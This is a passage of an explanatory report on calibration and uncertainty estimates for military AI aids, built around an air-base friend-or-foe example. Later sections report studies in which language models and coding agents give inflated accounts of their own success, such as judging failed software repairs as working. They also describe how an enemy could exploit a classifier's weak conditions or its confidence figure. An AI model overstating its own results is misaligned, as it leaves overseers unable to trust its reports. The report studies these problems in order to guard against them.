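The results always add up to 100%, but the formula doesn't tie them to how often the label is right. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, call them pseudo-probabilities. A more accurate model doesn't necessarily produce better ones. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that networks' confidence had become a poorer guide to how often they were right, even as they made fewer mistakes.

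Engineers can correct the percentages using flights whose true identity they know and that the aid was not trained on. The simplest method, temperature scaling, divides every score by the same number. Dividing by 4 turns the score of 3 into 0.75, and softmax then gives 68%, which matches how often the aid's "hostile" labels were right. The highest score remains the highest, so the labels and their accuracy don't change, as Minderer and colleagues (2021) note in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. But if "friendly" labels also had a score of 3, they too would drop to 68%, although 99.4% of them were right.

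Platt scaling can correct the confidence for both labels because it multiplies the scores by one number and then adds another. For the aid, engineers would take the "hostile" score minus the "friendly" score, multiply it by 0.98 and subtract 2.2. Converted back into percentages, the results are 68% for "hostile" labels and 99.4% for "friendly" ones. The 2.2 is the natural logarithm of 9, the number of friendly aircraft for each hostile one in the test. Almost all of the correction therefore accounts for how rare hostile aircraft were in the test, and it would be wrong on a night when they were common.

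### Measuring the error

To measure calibration, testers group a system's answers by stated confidence, for example putting all those between 60% and 70% together. They find the gap in each group between the average confidence and the proportion of right answers, then average the gaps, giving more weight to larger groups:

expected calibration error = sum over groups of (answers in the group ÷ all answers) × |proportion right − average confidence|

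Calibration error can miss a serious fault. Suppose the aid had displayed 95% beside every label in its 1,000 test flights. All the labels would fall into one group, and because 95% of them were right, the calibration error would be zero. If testers instead group "friendly" and "hostile" labels separately, the gap between displayed confidence and accuracy is 4.4 percentage points for "friendly" labels and 27.1 for "hostile" labels, which are the ones people fire on. The calibration error is then 0.86 × 0.044 + 0.14 × 0.271, or about 0.076.

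A system can also be well calibrated without being informative. An aid that displayed "10% hostile" for every aircraft would have been perfectly calibrated in the test, since 100 of the 1,000 aircraft were hostile, but useless. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025), a correction cut the calibration error of a rain-forecasting network from 0.089 to 0.008, while its accuracy stayed just under 80%.

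### When several models disagree

Engineers can also train several models for the same task, perhaps from different random starting points, and compare their answers. Such a group is an ensemble. Suppose four models judge two aircraft:

| | Chance of "hostile" from each model | Average | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| First aircraft | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Second aircraft | 95%, 95%, 5%, 5% | 50% | 0.71 |

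A display that showed only the average would treat the two aircraft alike. The disagreement column uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty. With two labels, entropy ranges from 0 when one label is certain to 1 when both are equally likely. Disagreement is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average of the models' individual entropies, which for the second aircraft is 1 − 0.29 = 0.71. The models agree that the first aircraft is ambiguous, which suggests noise. They have apparently learned different rules for the second, and the training data did not determine which rule was right.

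Researchers disagree on what to conclude from such a split. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in AI agents, considers an extreme case where only two possible models remain, each certain of a different answer. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its highest if it means disagreement between the models, but close to zero if it means the number of models still possible.

Agreement may be even more misleading, because four models that agree about an aircraft may simply share the same gap in knowledge. Young shows that disagreement among an ensemble's models depends on how engineers trained them. Under one kind of training, disagreement shrank about a thousandfold while the true epistemic uncertainty stayed the same. Under another, it mostly reflected the random numbers used to start training.

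### A set of answers with a guarantee

Conformal prediction takes a different approach. It replaces the single label with a set of labels, and promises that the set will contain the true one at least a chosen proportion of the time. That proportion is written 1 − α, where α is the error rate the user will accept. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give a recipe that works with any model. If the air base wants 95% (α = 0.05) and has 99 identified flights that the aid did not learn from, the steps are:

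1. For each flight, subtract the probability that the aid gave to the *true* label from 1. The result is large when the aid was badly wrong.
2. Sort the 99 results from smallest to largest and take number (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here that is 100 × 0.95, so the 95th. Suppose it is 0.80.
3. For each new aircraft, include every label whose own result would be 0.80 or less, meaning every label with a probability of at least 20%.

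With "civilian" added as a third label, three new aircraft might look like this:

| Friendly | Hostile | Civilian | Set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 95% | 2% | hostile |
| 30% | 62% | 8% | hostile, friendly |
| 36% | 34% | 30% | all three |

The guarantee comes from ranking the results. If the new flight is the same sort of flight as the other 99, its result is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It therefore has at least a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95, in which case the set includes the true label. The guarantee holds even if the aid's percentages are wrong, but poor percentages make the sets large or arbitrary.

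The guarantee requires the flights to be *exchangeable*, meaning that shuffling the old and new flights together would not change their probabilities. If an enemy adopts a new tactic, this assumption fails and the guarantee no longer holds.

Even when the assumption holds, the 95% is an average over all aircraft, and Hullman and colleagues warn that some published work has misread it as a guarantee for each individual case. In traffic like the test flights, the sets could include the true label for 895 of 900 friendly aircraft but only 55 of 100 hostile ones. The overall rate would still be 95%, but the sets would omit "hostile" for 45 of the 100 hostile aircraft. The base could set a separate cut-off for each type of aircraft, but it would need enough identified flights of each. With fewer than 19 identified hostile flights, the aid would have to include "hostile" in every set to guarantee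 95% for hostile aircraft.

A set also doesn't indicate which of its labels is more likely. Hullman and colleagues describe people using sets to check a judgement they have already made or to narrow their options. A defender could use the set "hostile, friendly" as a signal to look for other evidence, but it would not be enough to decide whether to fire.

### From a probability to a decision

A calibrated probability can be turned into a decision once somebody has judged how bad each mistake would be. Let *p* be the probability that an aircraft is hostile, *C*_wrong the cost of engaging a friendly aircraft and *C*_miss the cost of letting a hostile one through. Engaging has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *C*_wrong, and holding fire has an expected cost of *p* × *C*_miss. Engaging costs less only if:

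*p* > *C*_wrong ÷ (*C*_wrong + *C*_miss)

If the commander judges a wrong engagement to be 99 times as bad as a miss, the threshold is 99 ÷ 100, or 0.99. The aid's "hostile" labels, at 68%, are far below it. If the aircraft might be heading for a crowded barracks and the commander judges the two mistakes equally bad, the threshold drops to 0.5 and the same labels exceed it. How bad each mistake would be is a judgement about lives, which better calibration cannot provide. The law and the rules of engagement may also forbid an attack that the formula would allow.

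*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) argues that the aleatoric–epistemic division is too simple for everything researchers use it to describe. It proposes starting from the decision and defining uncertainty as the loss a person expects from the best available action. Suppose the loss is 99 for wrongly acting and 1 for wrongly holding. A defender who sees 50% should hold, with an expected loss of 0.5, while one who sees 99% faces an expected loss of 0.99 whether they act or hold. By this measure the second defender is more uncertain, although most people would regard 50% as the greatest possible doubt.

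When the probability that an aircraft is hostile falls below the threshold, the aid could pass the aircraft to a defender instead of labelling it "hostile". This deferral is worth the lost seconds if the defender has information that the aid lacks. Suppose that 90% of friendly crews would answer a radio call correctly, but only 1% of hostile ones. Among aircraft with a "hostile" label, a correct answer would cut the chance that the aircraft was hostile from 68% to about 2%. Silence would raise it to about 95%, still below the 99% threshold. The crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 fired after getting no reply, though their query was electronic.

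Hullman and colleagues point out that a machine's probability is based only on the information the machine was given. A defender who has heard the pilot's voice may therefore be right to overrule a perfectly calibrated aid. When people have no extra information, however, studies have tended to find that statistical models do better on average than human judgement. Deferring to a defender who sees only the aid's screen could then add delay and mistakes.

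### Uncertainty as a score for certification

Darling, Hesu and colleagues (2026) at Sandia National Laboratories, which works for the US nuclear security agency, want to use uncertainty to help certify AI systems that act in the physical world. *Toward Maturity-Based Certification of Embodied AI* proposes rating each quality of a system on a maturity scale. Its example scale for robustness has five levels, the lowest of which is informal testing of a few scenarios. At level 3, testers use measurements to choose scenarios. Level 4 requires statistical guarantees, such as those from conformal prediction, and level 5 requires mathematical proof.

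Their case study is a system that detects drones in images. The researchers use mainly ensembles to find the images the system is most uncertain about, generate similar artificial images, retrain the models on them and measure the uncertainty again. They can vary the drone, the weather, the terrain and the time of day, and can add birds to confuse the detector. In preliminary results, the detector was less likely to be right when its uncertainty was high. An uncertainty score needs at least this relationship to be useful, but the paper gives no figure for its strength.

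Nobody has yet certified anything with the method. The researchers acknowledge that they have not determined how much uncertainty should trigger an alert or a refusal to decide, or which features of a scene cause the uncertainty. They also don't know how to turn a finding such as high uncertainty over forest at dusk into a maturity level. The cost formula would help set the thresholds for alerts and refusals only if the score were a calibrated probability, which an ensemble's disagreement is not.

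They suggest that a requirement might read "system must maintain uncertainty below 0.3" in stated weather. Young's results make such a requirement risky if it measures uncertainty by ensemble disagreement, because a contractor might meet it by changing how the models are trained without making them better at finding drones. Retraining on artificial images could have the same effect by accident. A certifying authority would need to check the score against errors on real images that the developers have never seen.

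### Does showing confidence help?

The most encouraging experiment is McGuirl and Sarter's *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (2006), in which 30 instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with an aid that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half of the pilots knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the others saw continual updates of its confidence. Those who saw the updates had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice, estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely, and were more likely to reverse their first response if it didn't work.

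Pilots can feel whether the aircraft is responding, which gives them evidence independent of the aid. When they have less of this evidence, a bad aid can be worse than none. In a related simulator study of 27 pilots, *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, accurate advice about icing improved performance, but inaccurate advice made it worse than with no aid. Inaccurate advice did more harm when displays gave commands than when they described the aircraft's condition.

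Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, found that better-calibrated trust does not necessarily lead to better decisions. They asked 72 people to predict whether others earned more than $50,000 a year, with help from an AI model whose confidence percentages were well calibrated. People who saw the percentages adopted the model's answer more often when its confidence was over 80%, which is how calibrated trust should work. Yet their final answers were not significantly more accurate than those of people who saw no percentages.

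The likely reason is that the model and the people found the same cases hard. The model was right 75% of the time, and the participants, working alone, were right 65% of the time. When the model's confidence was high, participants mostly agreed with it already, and when it was low, those who rejected its answer had no better answer of their own. Each version of the experiment had only nine participants, so a modest improvement could have gone unnoticed.

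### Does it matter whether the figure is right?

Nizri and colleagues tested whether people respond to better calibration. In one experiment, 150 participants saw forecasts of rain and rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In another, 175 acted as loan officers. Correcting the model's percentages did not change how much people said they trusted it or how closely their decisions followed it.

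Exaggerating the corrected figures did bring decisions closer to the predictions. Psychologists have found that people tend to treat high probabilities as lower than they are. If people act on a stated 90% as though it were 80%, the display can show 90% when the true figure is 80%. This approach is doubtful for a weapon because the experiments measured agreement with the predictions, not the quality of the decisions. A defender who took the exaggerated figure literally could also fire when the true figure was below the commander's threshold.

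Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, found a much larger effect of calibration. They gave 184 people 20 difficult logic puzzles and an AI adviser that was right half the time. People's accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after they saw the advice when the AI's stated confidence was high for right answers and low for wrong ones. It rose by only 2 points when this was reversed. Participants often accepted wrong answers given with high confidence and rejected right answers given with low confidence.

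The two studies differ partly because Nizri and colleagues adjusted percentages that were moderately wrong on average, whereas Fregosi and colleagues compared confidence that pointed towards the truth with confidence that pointed away from it. The puzzle experiment shows that people follow such signals and that bad ones do harm, but it doesn't show that displaying confidence is better than leaving it out, because every piece of advice came with a confidence label.

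Two other experiments give reasons for caution. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), an AI system's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to its answer, and the quality of its explanation mattered considerably. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), explanations made participants more confident but not more accurate. They were right 49.8% of the time after seeing an AI system's answer and 48.8% after also seeing its explanation. The AI system was right about 76% of the time, so they would have done better to copy its answers.

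### Learning to correct a misleading figure

People may be able to make up for a system's poor calibration if they see enough results. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, showed 200 people a cloud of moving dots, an AI system's answer about which colour was more common, and the system's confidence. Participants judged whether the answer was right and immediately learned whether they were correct. The colours were equally common, so people could succeed only by working out what the confidence figures meant.

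| AI system's confidence | Correct judgements, first 10 trials | Last 10 of 50 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

Participants learned to discount an overconfident system almost perfectly. Li and Steyvers describe this learning with an equation of the same form as Platt scaling, in which people adjust one number for their general trust and another for how much weight they give to changes in confidence. Participants found it much harder to learn to use reversed confidence. About 44% of those who saw it failed to reach 60% accuracy late in the experiment, compared with fewer than 15% in each other group.

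Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, found no such learning among 418 British adults who rated an AI system's judgements of 15 skin lesions. A warning that small changes to an image could alter the result affected people's ratings of individual cases, but not their overall trust in the system. The cases people saw explained about 31% of the variation in how well their case-by-case trust matched the system's performance, while what they read beforehand explained about 3%. Unlike Li and Steyvers's participants, they did not find out which judgements were correct, which may be why experience didn't help them.

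Defenders at an air base are usually closer to the second situation, unless exercises show them promptly which labels were wrong.

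## When do uncertainty estimates fail?

Defenders who see results promptly can learn how far to discount the air-base aid's percentages, but only for particular aircraft, weather and enemy behaviour. When any of these changes, what they learned may no longer hold, and the mathematics behind the percentages may not either. The percentages can also mislead when nothing has changed, because most guarantees about uncertainty hold only on average.

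### Averages that hide a weak group

The sets of labels from conformal prediction can be unreliable in particular conditions, just as they can for hostile aircraft, while still containing the true label 95% of the time overall. Researchers call this proportion *coverage*. Suppose nine flights in ten take place in ordinary conditions, where coverage is 99%. The rest take place under radio jamming, where coverage is only 59%. The average is still 95%:

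0.90 × 0.99 + 0.10 × 0.59 = 0.95

The guarantee allows about five misses in every 100 flights, wherever they occur. Here, about four of those five fall among the ten jammed flights, so during jamming about two sets in five omit the right answer, and nothing on the screen would warn defenders of this.

A guarantee for each individual aircraft would solve the problem, but *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (2024) notes that mathematicians have proved such a guarantee impossible without assumptions about the data. No two flights share exactly the same speed, height, route and weather, so the aid has no record of how often it was right in identical circumstances.

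Separate cut-offs can protect groups that engineers name in advance, but engineers have to think of the right groups, and the number of groups grows quickly as conditions are added. Five yes-or-no conditions, such as darkness and jamming, produce 32 combinations. *Conformal Methods for Quantifying Uncertainty in Spatiotemporal Data* (2022) describes ways to protect overlapping groups instead, such as all night flights and all jammed flights.

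Uncertainty is still difficult to estimate for rare groups. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) tested predictions of how Alzheimer's disease would progress. For one rare group of patients, calibrating separately produced ranges as little as a fifth as wide as calibrating on all patients together, and these narrower ranges missed the patients' true results. The paper's remedy includes using the range from all patients as a minimum, so that calibrating on a small group can widen the range but not narrow it.

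The miss rate also depends on luck in the calibration data. Conformal prediction's guarantee averages over all the batches that engineers might have drawn, but an air base has only one batch to calibrate on. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes that an unusual batch could lead to misses on nearly all future cases without violating the guarantee.

### When hostile aircraft become rare

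A detector can keep exactly the same error rates while its alarms change meaning. Suppose one raises an alarm for 95% of hostile aircraft and 1% of friendly ones:

| | One track in 10 is hostile | One track in 1,000 is hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Tracks | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Hostile aircraft | 100 | 100 |
| Correct alarms | 95 | 95 |
| False alarms | 9 | 999 |
| Chance that an alarm is right | 91% | 9% |

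The calculation is easiest with odds:

odds of "hostile" after an alarm = odds before it × (detection rate ÷ false-alarm rate)

An alarm from this detector multiplies the odds by 95, raising them from 1:9 to 95:9 in busy times but only from 1:999 to 95:999 in quiet ones. The air-base aid's "hostile" label multiplies the odds by only 19, because the aid mislabels 5% of friendly aircraft. The label is right 68% of the time when one aircraft in ten is hostile, as in the tests. It would be right about 2% of the time if one in 1,000 were hostile, and 95% if half were.

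This is the easiest failure to repair, provided that somebody knows the new proportion of hostile aircraft, or *base rate*. Intelligence staff may be able to estimate it. Engineers can also infer it from how often the detector raises an alarm:

base rate = (share of tracks with alarms − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

If 5% of tracks set off the alarm, the base rate is 0.04 ÷ 0.94, or about 4%. But the formula works only if the detector's error rates haven't changed. Suppose bad weather doubles the false-alarm rate to 2% when only one track in 1,000 is hostile. About 2.1% of tracks will then set off the alarm, and the formula will give a base rate of about 1.2%, nearly 12 times the true one.

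### New terrain, sensors and tactics

Weather can change a system's error rates as well as its base rate, and the system's confidence may not fall to match. To see why, imagine a very simple aid that judges aircraft only by speed. Engineers trained it on flights between 300 and 500 knots. It gives "friendly" a score of 0, and calculates the "hostile" score by subtracting 400 from the speed and dividing by 50. Softmax then turns the scores into percentages:

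| Speed in knots | "Hostile" score | Displayed chance of "hostile" |
|---|---|---|
| 450 | 1 | 73% |
| 500 | 2 | 88% |
| 700 | 6 | 99.8% |

The aid's training data included no aircraft at 700 knots, yet the aid gives its highest confidence percentages to aircraft at that speed. The percentage depends on how far an aircraft is from the dividing line between the two labels, not on how closely it resembles the aircraft in the training data. Real networks are far more complicated but can fail in a similar way.

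Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) measured the problem on a large scale in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* Among other tests, they distorted photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five levels of intensity. Both accuracy and calibration worsened as the distortion grew. Temperature scaling, fitted on undistorted photographs, worked well when the distortion was mild but much less well when it was severe. Ensembles held up best, and combining five models gave most of the benefit.

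Some newer networks do better on unfamiliar images, though partly because two errors offset each other. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that three recent networks were underconfident about ordinary photographs. Unfamiliar images tend to raise a network's confidence relative to its accuracy, which brought these networks closer to calibration. On a new collection of real photographs, their calibration error fell by 0.022 to 0.037, while that of three older networks rose by 0.016 to 0.051.

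Correcting the underconfidence removed this margin of safety. Temperature scaling cut one recent network's calibration error on ordinary photographs from 0.094 to 0.016. But under the most severe distortion, another network's error was 0.034 higher with temperature scaling than without it. A contractor who tuned a system to score well in an acceptance test could therefore make its calibration worse in the field.

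Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested something closer to a military task, using 16 image models to classify satellite and aerial scenes. The models averaged 84% accuracy on clean images. The researchers then added artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur at five levels:

| Disturbance | Accuracy at the middle level | Accuracy at the worst level |
|---|---|---|
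| Cloud and shadow | 34% | 15% |
| Sensor noise | 15% | 8% |
| Motion blur | 66% | 47% |

Confidence did not fall nearly as far as accuracy. Calibration error was about 0.04 on clean images, but under the heaviest cloud it ranged from 0.32 to 0.82, depending on the model. Temperature scaling made almost no difference. Ensembles helped somewhat at the middle level of cloud but worsened at least one model's calibration at the heaviest. A classifier designed to represent its own uncertainty roughly halved the error under heavy cloud but tripled it on clean images.

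Letting the models decline to answer on the tenth of images where they were least confident improved their accuracy on the rest when the images were clean. This benefit shrank to nothing as the disturbance grew, because the models were confident about many of their mistakes. A rule that sent only low-confidence images to a human analyst would fail in the same way.

Surprisingly, models trained on satellite and aerial images became more overconfident than models trained on everyday photographs. Lehmann and colleagues suggest that the first group had learned to ignore disturbances. Cloud cover would then change their internal representation of an image less, so the classifier's confidence would fall little. The evidence is only a correlation, and the two groups of models also differed in design and size.

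A real system might do better, because the clouds were artificial and the researchers added a simple classifier to each model without retraining the model itself. But the heaviest cloud covered the whole image, which a human analyst would have noticed immediately. The models' calibration ranking on clean images was almost unrelated to their ranking under cloud, so a buyer who tested systems only in clear weather would not learn which was best calibrated for bad weather.

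### An enemy who looks for weaknesses

An enemy can create particular conditions because the software fails in them, whereas cloud cover occurs regardless of the software's weaknesses. The aid's 95% coverage depended on one flight in ten meeting jamming. An enemy who discovered the weakness could jam every flight, and coverage would fall to 59%. This would happen even though each flight resembled some of the test flights, because the proportion of jammed flights would have changed.

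An aid's average test result weights each condition by its share of the test, but an enemy will try to make the aid work only in the worst condition that the enemy can find and has the resources to create. A commander who expects a capable enemy should therefore ask about the aid's weakest known result as well as its average.

An enemy can target the confidence figure too. The same software produces both the label and the confidence figure, so an input that causes a wrong label may also cause high confidence, and defenders can't count on low confidence to reveal deception. An enemy might also try to make the aid uncertain about every aircraft. If the aid's safeguard is to pass uncertain cases to defenders, who have 20 seconds for each one, they could face more decisions than they can make.

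Past attacks are a poor guide to how often the next kind will occur, because an enemy can repeat attacks that work and drop those that don't. The Defense Department's guidebook recommends adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. But testers may miss a weakness that an enemy with more time or different ideas could find. For some models, researchers can prove that no alteration to the input below a certain size will change the answer, but an enemy may be able to make larger alterations.

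### Language models and agents

A language model can state how confident it is, but it produces that figure the same way it produces the rest of its answer. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, argues that language models have learned how people express confidence, not how often they themselves are right. If so, we have no reason to expect the figure to be equally accurate on every task, and results from 2026 show that its accuracy varies greatly between tasks.

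OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was almost perfectly calibrated at detecting AI-generated portraits. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports that the model's average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, compared with a gap of 29 points for an older model, Llama 4 Maverick.

Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, asked flagship models from six companies 41 questions about a folder of invented financial records. GPT-5.6 Sol typically claimed about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time. The confidence of Anthropic's Fable 5 was much closer to its accuracy. When it claimed at least 90% confidence, its average was about 94%. It was right on 95% of those answers if the folder held only relevant documents and 89% if it also held irrelevant ones.

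The gap between estimated and actual success was largest on unsolved mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose open problems that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of solving. Its average estimated chance of success was 61.7%, but it solved only nine of the 87 problems it attempted, or 10.3%.

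The way the model chose the problems probably widened the gap. The problems a model rates as easy include many whose difficulty it has underestimated, so choosing the ones it rates most promising also selects for overconfidence. A headquarters would make the same error if it asked an agent for 20 plans and picked the one with the highest stated chance of success.

The estimates were still useful for ranking. In about 71% of random pairings of a solved problem with an unsolved one, the solved problem had the higher estimate. Problems with an estimate of at least 75% were more than three times as likely to be solved as the rest. Staff could reasonably use such estimates to decide which plan to examine first, but not to judge how much risk they are taking.

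A model's overconfidence may depend more on the task than on the choice of model. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested models that check text for false or unsupported statements. Two GPT-6 models were overconfident by 16 and 18 points. Among models specialised for such checks, the data set accounted for 58% of the variation in overconfidence, and the model for 15%. An armed force therefore can't assume that a model's calibration on a public benchmark will carry over to intelligence reports.

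### Mistakes over many steps

Agents carry out tasks in many steps, which makes calibration harder. If each step has a 98% chance of success and the steps are independent, an agent will complete 20 steps without an error 67% of the time (0.98²⁰) and 50 steps 36% of the time. A user who sees 98% at every step may not realise that a 50-step task will probably fail.

Multiplying the figures isn't always right either. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, give an example with two steps that both depend on the same coin toss. Each step succeeds half the time, so a stated confidence of 50% is perfectly calibrated for each, and multiplying gives 25% for the whole task. If both steps succeed on heads, the true figure is 50%. If one needs heads and the other needs tails, it is zero. For two steps with success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ and a correlation of ρ between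 their results:

chance that both succeed = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

When a task has more than two steps, the correlations between pairs of steps aren't enough to calculate the uncertainty of the whole task. An agent that misreads a map reference at the start may get everything after it wrong, while another may notice a failed step and retry it.

Lin and colleagues also tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over whole tasks hid overconfidence that appeared only in the later steps. Late warnings are less useful because the agent may already have done something irreversible.

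Models showed a similar decline on Sánchez's questions, which are fairly short tasks. When irrelevant documents surrounded the evidence, the six models correctly answered 92–100% of questions that required two linked look-ups, but only 38–71% of those that required five. Under the study's main scoring, the models stated at least 80% confidence in 72% of their wrong answers. The study is small, and its automatic scoring rejected some correct answers. Revised scoring lowers the 72% to about half. Sánchez plans to extend the test to defence staff work, possibly including legal review of target lists.

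Agents also tend to be too optimistic about finished work. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked three models to judge whether software repairs by the same models had succeeded on 100 tasks:

| Model | Average predicted success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

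Platt scaling, using the known outcomes, reduced the GPT model's calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01. However, the model gave a working repair a higher estimate than a failed one only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The corrected estimates must therefore be close to 35% for almost every repair, which makes them well calibrated but gives an engineer little idea of which repairs to check.

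Comparing answers from several models may not help much. Before the repairs began, the three models agreed in 87% of cases on whether a task would succeed, but they were right in only 13% of those cases. Sánchez also found that models from different companies tended to fail on the same questions, although the strength of this pattern depended on how the answers were marked. A commander who treated agreement between three agents as independent confirmation could be relying on a mistake that all three share.

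Forces that expect jamming may want small models that run on a local device. Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) found in *Blind Spots* that two such models overestimated their success rates on computer tasks by 22 and 38 percentage points, while a much larger model overestimated its own by 13. On one task, a small model and the large one both predicted an 88% chance of success. In 32 attempts each, the large model succeeded 26 times and the small one 0 times.

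### Events outside the model

The failures above all involve outcomes the system has labels for, but uncertainty estimates can also fail when the correct label is missing. The air-base aid's "friendly" and "hostile" percentages always add up to 100%, so it can't indicate that neither label fits, even when the object is a weather balloon.

Ovadia and colleagues showed letters to networks that had learned only handwritten digits, and most uncertainty methods still produced high confidence that the letters were digits. How the methods compared also depended on the data. Temperature scaling coped with severe distortion less well than ensembles, but it produced the most uncertain answers when networks trained on small photographs saw images of house numbers.

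Conformal prediction doesn't solve the problem, because it builds its sets from the same list of labels. Suppose the aid again has three labels and a 20% cut-off. The three percentages add up to 100%, so at least one must be 33% or more, and the set will always contain at least one label. If the object is a balloon, which isn't on the list, every label in the set will be wrong.

Engineers could add an "other" label and train it on balloons and birds. That would help with balloons and birds, but a new kind of decoy might look more like a friendly aircraft than a balloon or bird. They could also reserve a fixed 1% probability for "none of these". But they couldn't tell from the flights they have whether 1% is better than 0.1% or 10%, so the number would be a judgement.

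Software that calculates the uncertainty of a label leaves out most of the ways the people and equipment around it can fail, including some of the most important. In 2003, an officer ordered Patriot launchers to "ready" without realising that this would make them fire. Even a perfectly calibrated probability that the track was a missile would not have included the chance of that misunderstanding.

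### What repairs have to assume

Uncertainty estimates can still work well when conditions stay the same. Researchers have developed several ways to cope with change, but each depends on an assumption that an enemy or a new environment may break.

*Shift detectors* compare new data with the training data and warn when they differ. Lehmann and colleagues suggest basing them on a network's internal representation of an image, which changed as the disturbance grew even when confidence stayed high. A detector works only if the change is visible in whatever it measures. It might detect a new type of radar, but could easily miss drones that copy the speeds, routes and radio replies of returning friendly aircraft. It may also warn about unfamiliar data that wouldn't cause mistakes.

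Better training may leave less calibration error to correct afterward. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) presents a training method with lower calibration error than most competing methods at every level of artificial distortion tested. The benefit will carry over to a battlefield only if conditions there resemble those distortions.

*Recalibration in the field* uses recent cases to correct the percentages, which requires the true answers for enough of those cases. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) describes a method that works without true answers by adjusting one model's confidence to match a second model's on the new data. This assumes that the second model's confidence remains reliable, although the paper acknowledges that such models tend to become somewhat overconfident when conditions change.

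*Weighted conformal prediction* gives more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new conditions. If jamming affected 5% of the calibration flights but will affect half of tonight's, each jammed flight should count 19 times as much as an ordinary one. Engineers have to know both proportions, and the method assumes that jammed flights tonight will be like those in the calibration data. It also can't help with a condition that never occurred in calibration, because there are no such flights to weight.

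*Adaptive conformal prediction* doesn't require engineers to know how conditions have changed. It adjusts the target error rate after every case, making the sets larger after a miss and slightly smaller after a success:

new target = old target + step size × (permitted error rate − 1 if the set missed, or − 0 if it didn't)

With a permitted error rate of 5% and a step size of 0.01, a miss lowers the target error rate by 0.0095 and a success raises it by 0.0005. One miss balances 19 successes, so the long-run error rate settles near one in 20, even if the data keep changing. This does not guarantee the same rate on any particular night. The sets could miss most of the aircraft in the first raid that uses a new tactic, then miss so few over weeks of ordinary flights that the average returns to about 5%.

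The adaptive method also needs the true identity of each aircraft soon after displaying its set. An air base can usually identify friendly aircraft that land, but it may never identify an aircraft that turned away or that its defenders destroyed far out at sea. If engineers update the aid using only the aircraft they can identify, it will become well calibrated for returning friendly flights but may get no better at recognising the aircraft that defenders most need to identify.

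## How much can testing prove?

Testers can count how often the air-base aid fails without relying on its own percentages or knowing how the software works. How many trials they need depends mainly on how low a failure rate they want to demonstrate.

### How many trials without a failure?

Suppose the base receives an improved aid, and the approving authority wants evidence that it labels fewer than 1% of friendly aircraft "hostile". Let *p* be the chance of this mistake on each friendly flight. The aid gets one flight right with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* flights in a row with probability (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. If *p* were 1%, the aid would have a 37% chance of getting through 100 flights without a mistake, and just under a 5% chance of getting through 299. Testers who see 299 correct labels in a row can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. Solving (1 − *p*)*ⁿ* =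 0.05 for *n* gives the general formula:

*n* = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *p*)

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% (one in 10,000) | 29,956 |

For a low failure rate *p*, the number of failure-free trials needed, *n*, is roughly 3 ÷ *p*. Even a failure rate of one in 10,000 would have given Patriot about four false missile tracks in the 2003 Iraq war, so that standard is not excessively strict. Demonstrating it would take two years of flights without a mistake at a base where 40 friendly aircraft land each day. Patriot's testers had only tens of passes by live aircraft before that war, and even 50 passes without a failure would have ruled out only failure rates above about 6%.

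The 95% means that an aid with a failure rate of 1% or more would pass the test at most one time in 20. It doesn't mean that an aid that has passed is 95% likely to be good enough, because that also depends on how likely it was to be good enough before the test. Even an aid that mislabels one friendly aircraft in 200, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of passing.

If testers permit one failure, they need the chance of *at most* one to be below 5%:

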